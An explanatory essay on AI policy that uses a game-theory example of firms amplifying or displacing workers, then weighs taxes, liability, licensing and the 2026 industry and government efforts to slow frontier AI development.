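A small example shows why competitors might all displace workers even when none of them wants to. Suppose two companies can each build systems that either amplify workers or displace them. The table gives their yearly profits in billions of dollars.

| | B amplifies | B displaces |
|---|---|---|
| **A amplifies** | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 1, B earns 8 |
| **A displaces** | A earns 8, B earns 1 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

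If B amplifies, A earns 8 by displacing and only 6 by amplifying. If B displaces, A earns 4 by displacing and only 1 by amplifying. So whatever B does, A earns more by displacing, and the same is true for B. Both displace and earn 4 each, when they would have earned 6 each if both had amplified.

Now suppose the government charges $2.5 billion a year to any company that displaces. A company that displaces alone now earns $5.5 billion, less than the $6 billion it would earn if both amplified, so A should amplify if it expects B to. If both displace, each earns $1.5 billion, still more than the $1 billion it would earn by amplifying alone, so A should displace if it expects B to. With these numbers, A should amplify whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to do so. A promise from B to amplify can therefore change A's decision if A believes it, which it could not do before the charge. With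 a charge above $3 billion, each company should amplify whatever the other does.

The charge could be liability for damage instead of a tax. If displacing systems had a 1 in 20 chance each year of causing $70 billion of damage, and the company had to pay for it, its expected cost would be $3.5 billion a year. A subsidy of more than $3 billion for amplifying would work equally well, but taxpayers would pay for it.

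Inspections can help even without a charge, if the companies meet year after year and each will retaliate when the other cheats. Over ten years, two companies that keep an agreement to amplify earn 60 each. A company that cheats from the start earns 8 a year until its rival finds out and 4 a year after that. If the rival finds out after one year, the cheat earns 44 in total and would have done better to keep its word. Cheating pays only if it stays hidden for more than five years. (If both knew when the contest would end, they would be tempted to cheat near the end.)

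The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which provided for no inspections, and then secretly built an enormous germ-weapons programme.

This reasoning fails if the company that cheats gains a permanent lead. A company whose machines improve themselves might be so far ahead within a year that its rival can't retaliate. It would then earn 8 a year, or 80 in total, so inspectors would have to catch it before it gained that lead. A third company that hasn't signed the agreement can also undermine it.

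The example assumes that both companies would prefer that neither displaces workers. If both would earn 10 by displacing them, the companies face no dilemma and have no reason to agree to anything. In that case the workers lose, but the table doesn't include their pay, and only a government could act for them.

### Changing the order of inventions

In a 2002 paper on human extinction, Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. Bostrom thought that if scientists keep going, they will eventually reach every important capability, which is close to what Barnett and colleagues believe. But the order in which capabilities arrive can still change. If a way to make a new virus arrives in 2030 and a vaccine in 2035, people are exposed for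 five years. Delaying the first by three years and speeding up the second by two would make both arrive in 2033 and remove those five years of exposure.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, developed the idea in November 2023 under the name defensive acceleration. He wanted engineers to work on technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as air filters that stop infections, software that is hard to break into, and tools that help people check claims. He also wanted these defences to avoid giving one central authority more power. Encryption meets both requirements, so by his criteria the American government's failure to restrict it was a good outcome.

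Buterin's proposal would make amplification safer by reducing the harm that people can do when they misuse it. But many technologies help both attackers and defenders. A program that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner fix them or a thief exploit them, so much depends on who gets it first.

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson looked for evidence from the past thousand years that people can choose technology's direction. They argue that new machines have benefited most people only when workers had enough power to claim a share of the gains, or when the machines created new work for them. In medieval England, better mills and farming methods enriched landowners and paid for cathedrals, while peasants gained little. In early industrial Britain, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 but real wages rose by only 12%,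 according to the economic historian Robert Allen. Wages grew much faster later in the nineteenth century, when railways and new industries needed more workers, and workers were winning the right to organise and to vote.

War and rapid population growth may explain part of the early stagnation, so the history doesn't prove that power made the difference. If Acemoglu and Johnson are right about the history, it supports Brynjolfsson's warning that people have to bargain while they are still needed. Acemoglu and Johnson want computing to aim for "machine usefulness" and count Engelbart and Licklider among its pioneers.

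### Technology that keeps people needed

Drago hopes that tools that assist people can repeat the success of renewable energy. For decades solar power cost far more than coal, but governments subsidised it and manufacturers got better with practice. Panels have become about 20% cheaper each time the total number produced has doubled, so ten doublings cut the price to about 11% of what it was. He thinks assistive tools could follow a similar curve, because they have many more potential customers than systems that replace whole departments, and their makers can learn faster from them. He wants to start now, while ordinary people still have money to spend.

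Solar power succeeded partly because its customers get the same electricity that coal would have given them. But an employer who buys a tool for a worker instead of a replacement still has to pay the worker's wage, so the tool has to be worth that much more to him. Solar panels and coal plants are also separate technologies, whereas an assistant and an agent often run on the same model, so money spent on the assistant may also improve the agent. Renewables have not yet done what Drago wants from augmentation. They supply about a third of the world's electricity, rather than the nearly half he mentions, and the world burned more coal in 2024 than in any earlier year.

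Drago and his co-author Rudolf Laine have also proposed specific technologies, including a personal AI system that is trained on one person's knowledge, is loyal only to her, and could work and negotiate for her. Drago's company, Workshop Labs, is trying to build it, so he has a commercial interest in the outcome, as Mechanize has in the opposite one. Such a system might earn its owner an income, but once it had learned what she knows, it might work without her, and her income would then come from owning it rather than from her own work.

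Drago and Laine also want cheap models that small businesses can run on their own computers. These would stop a few companies from collecting all the profits, but criminals could use them too, so Drago and Laine want defences like Buterin's built first. Drago also favours very powerful systems for single problems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. These systems give biologists answers they could not get before but do not replace the biologists, and they would stay within Aguirre's limits.

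### Taxes, research money, liability and licences

American tax law favours machines over workers. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that it taxed labour at more than 25% and investment in software and equipment at about 5%. Suppose a worker can do a job for $50,000 a year and a machine for $55,000. With those taxes added, the worker costs $62,500 and the machine $57,750, so the firm buys the machine even though it is less efficient. If the government taxed both at 15%, the worker would cost $57,500 and the machine $63,250, so the firm would keep the worker.

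This reform would prevent much of the automation that Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so", and it doesn't require officials to decide whether a program amplifies or displaces. But it stops working as machines get cheaper. If the machine cost $10,000, the government would have to tax it at 400% to save the job, even with no tax on the worker.

Public research money can pay for technology that has no market yet. Drago's example is the Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon in 1969, long before any company would have done so. It also gave early chipmakers a reliable customer. But nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972, and amplifying tools funded by a government would similarly need buyers after the grants end.

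Liability discourages companies from building systems that cause injuries a court can recognise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi quotes a proposal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they followed every AI regulation. Both think liability is necessary but not enough. It can't fully deter a company from risking a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, because the company would go bankrupt before paying in full. It also doesn't compensate a clerk who is dismissed because her employer no longer needs her, since the dismissal is lawful.

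Licensing rules can require that a person do a job. In most countries only trained professionals may prescribe drugs, and US airlines must have two pilots in the cockpit however good the autopilot is. These rules keep human judgement in use, but they also protect the incomes of people already in the profession, at their customers' expense. Governments can also relax them, as Utah did in January 2026 when it began a trial in which an AI system renews some routine prescriptions. Licences for AI models serve a different purpose. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei wants a regulator to be able to ban the release of a model that is too dangerous. The regulator would check whether a model could help people make bioweapons or could escape human control, and would presumably approve a safe model even if it could replace every bookkeeper in the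 country.

### Attempts to slow down in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, warned that machines might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control them. It said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is much the same trap as the one in the table. The statement asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing the whole industry. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and some were senior enough to influence what their companies did.

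In September, Amodei (2026) used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to call for slowing AI development. He wrote that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies then agree on limits, and that governments seek an agreement with countries such as China. He wrote that some of the agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government help. This is presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals.

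Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The companies gave up little by doing so. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* notes that one supporter, Elon Musk, thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies might keep new capabilities from the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, since regulation changes what is profitable. But he didn't want the pace set by the head of the company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

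Neither the United States nor China, the two governments that mattered most, was willing to slow down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. CBS News reported later in September that Trump had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary and unenforceable. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

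Two companies nevertheless held back work, at some disadvantage to themselves. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which it said had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It said it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), dated 30 November, set out principles for a law and said that Anthropic had meanwhile delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his claim that six weeks is substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

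These delays are evidence against the simplest version of Vinge's argument, in which no competitor ever gives up an advantage. But the companies may only have feared an accident more than a short delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one. The delay was probably real, though, because Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than a month in an October filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Even so, the company released new models in September and November, and smaller-scale research continued. Zvi reports that OpenAI and Google also released new models in November.

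Embedded evaluators could carry out the inspections an agreement needs, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have started to admit them. Zvi finds that neither has given them the full access it promised, partly because both want to protect their trade secrets. Any agreement that depends on catching cheating early would need evaluators to have better access.

Amodei also proposes limiting how quickly companies can use new models to build better ones. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new leading model for research that would make later models more capable, and he wants the law to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. If each generation takes 120 days to build, a 90-day wait makes the cycle 75% longer. If machines later cut the building time to 10 days, the same wait would make the cycle ten times as long. With a 90-day wait, a company could use each model to help build the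 next no more than about four times a year, however fast the machines became. That would give people some chance to understand each generation before the next arrived.

Amodei still calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis published by the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind without American work to follow. They learn from American models' answers, copy methods that have already worked, and sometimes obtain secrets. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese companies would have less to learn from and might slow down too. Limits on American computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. A complete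 stop would be riskier, because Chinese companies could keep copying until they reached the point where the Americans had stopped. The estimates are rough, but they suggest that, for a moderate slowdown, Vinge was wrong to say that somebody else would simply get there first.

Most of these measures concern how fast AI improves, but a model that arrives six weeks late can still replace the same people. OpenAI's latest proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, addresses the choice between amplification and displacement more directly. In it, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They suggest measuring models partly by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if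 it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

Altman would let the limits rise as safety measures improve and as people become more capable. A company that wanted to build a more intelligent machine would then have a commercial reason to amplify people first, provided somebody could measure both what people can understand and what the machine can do.
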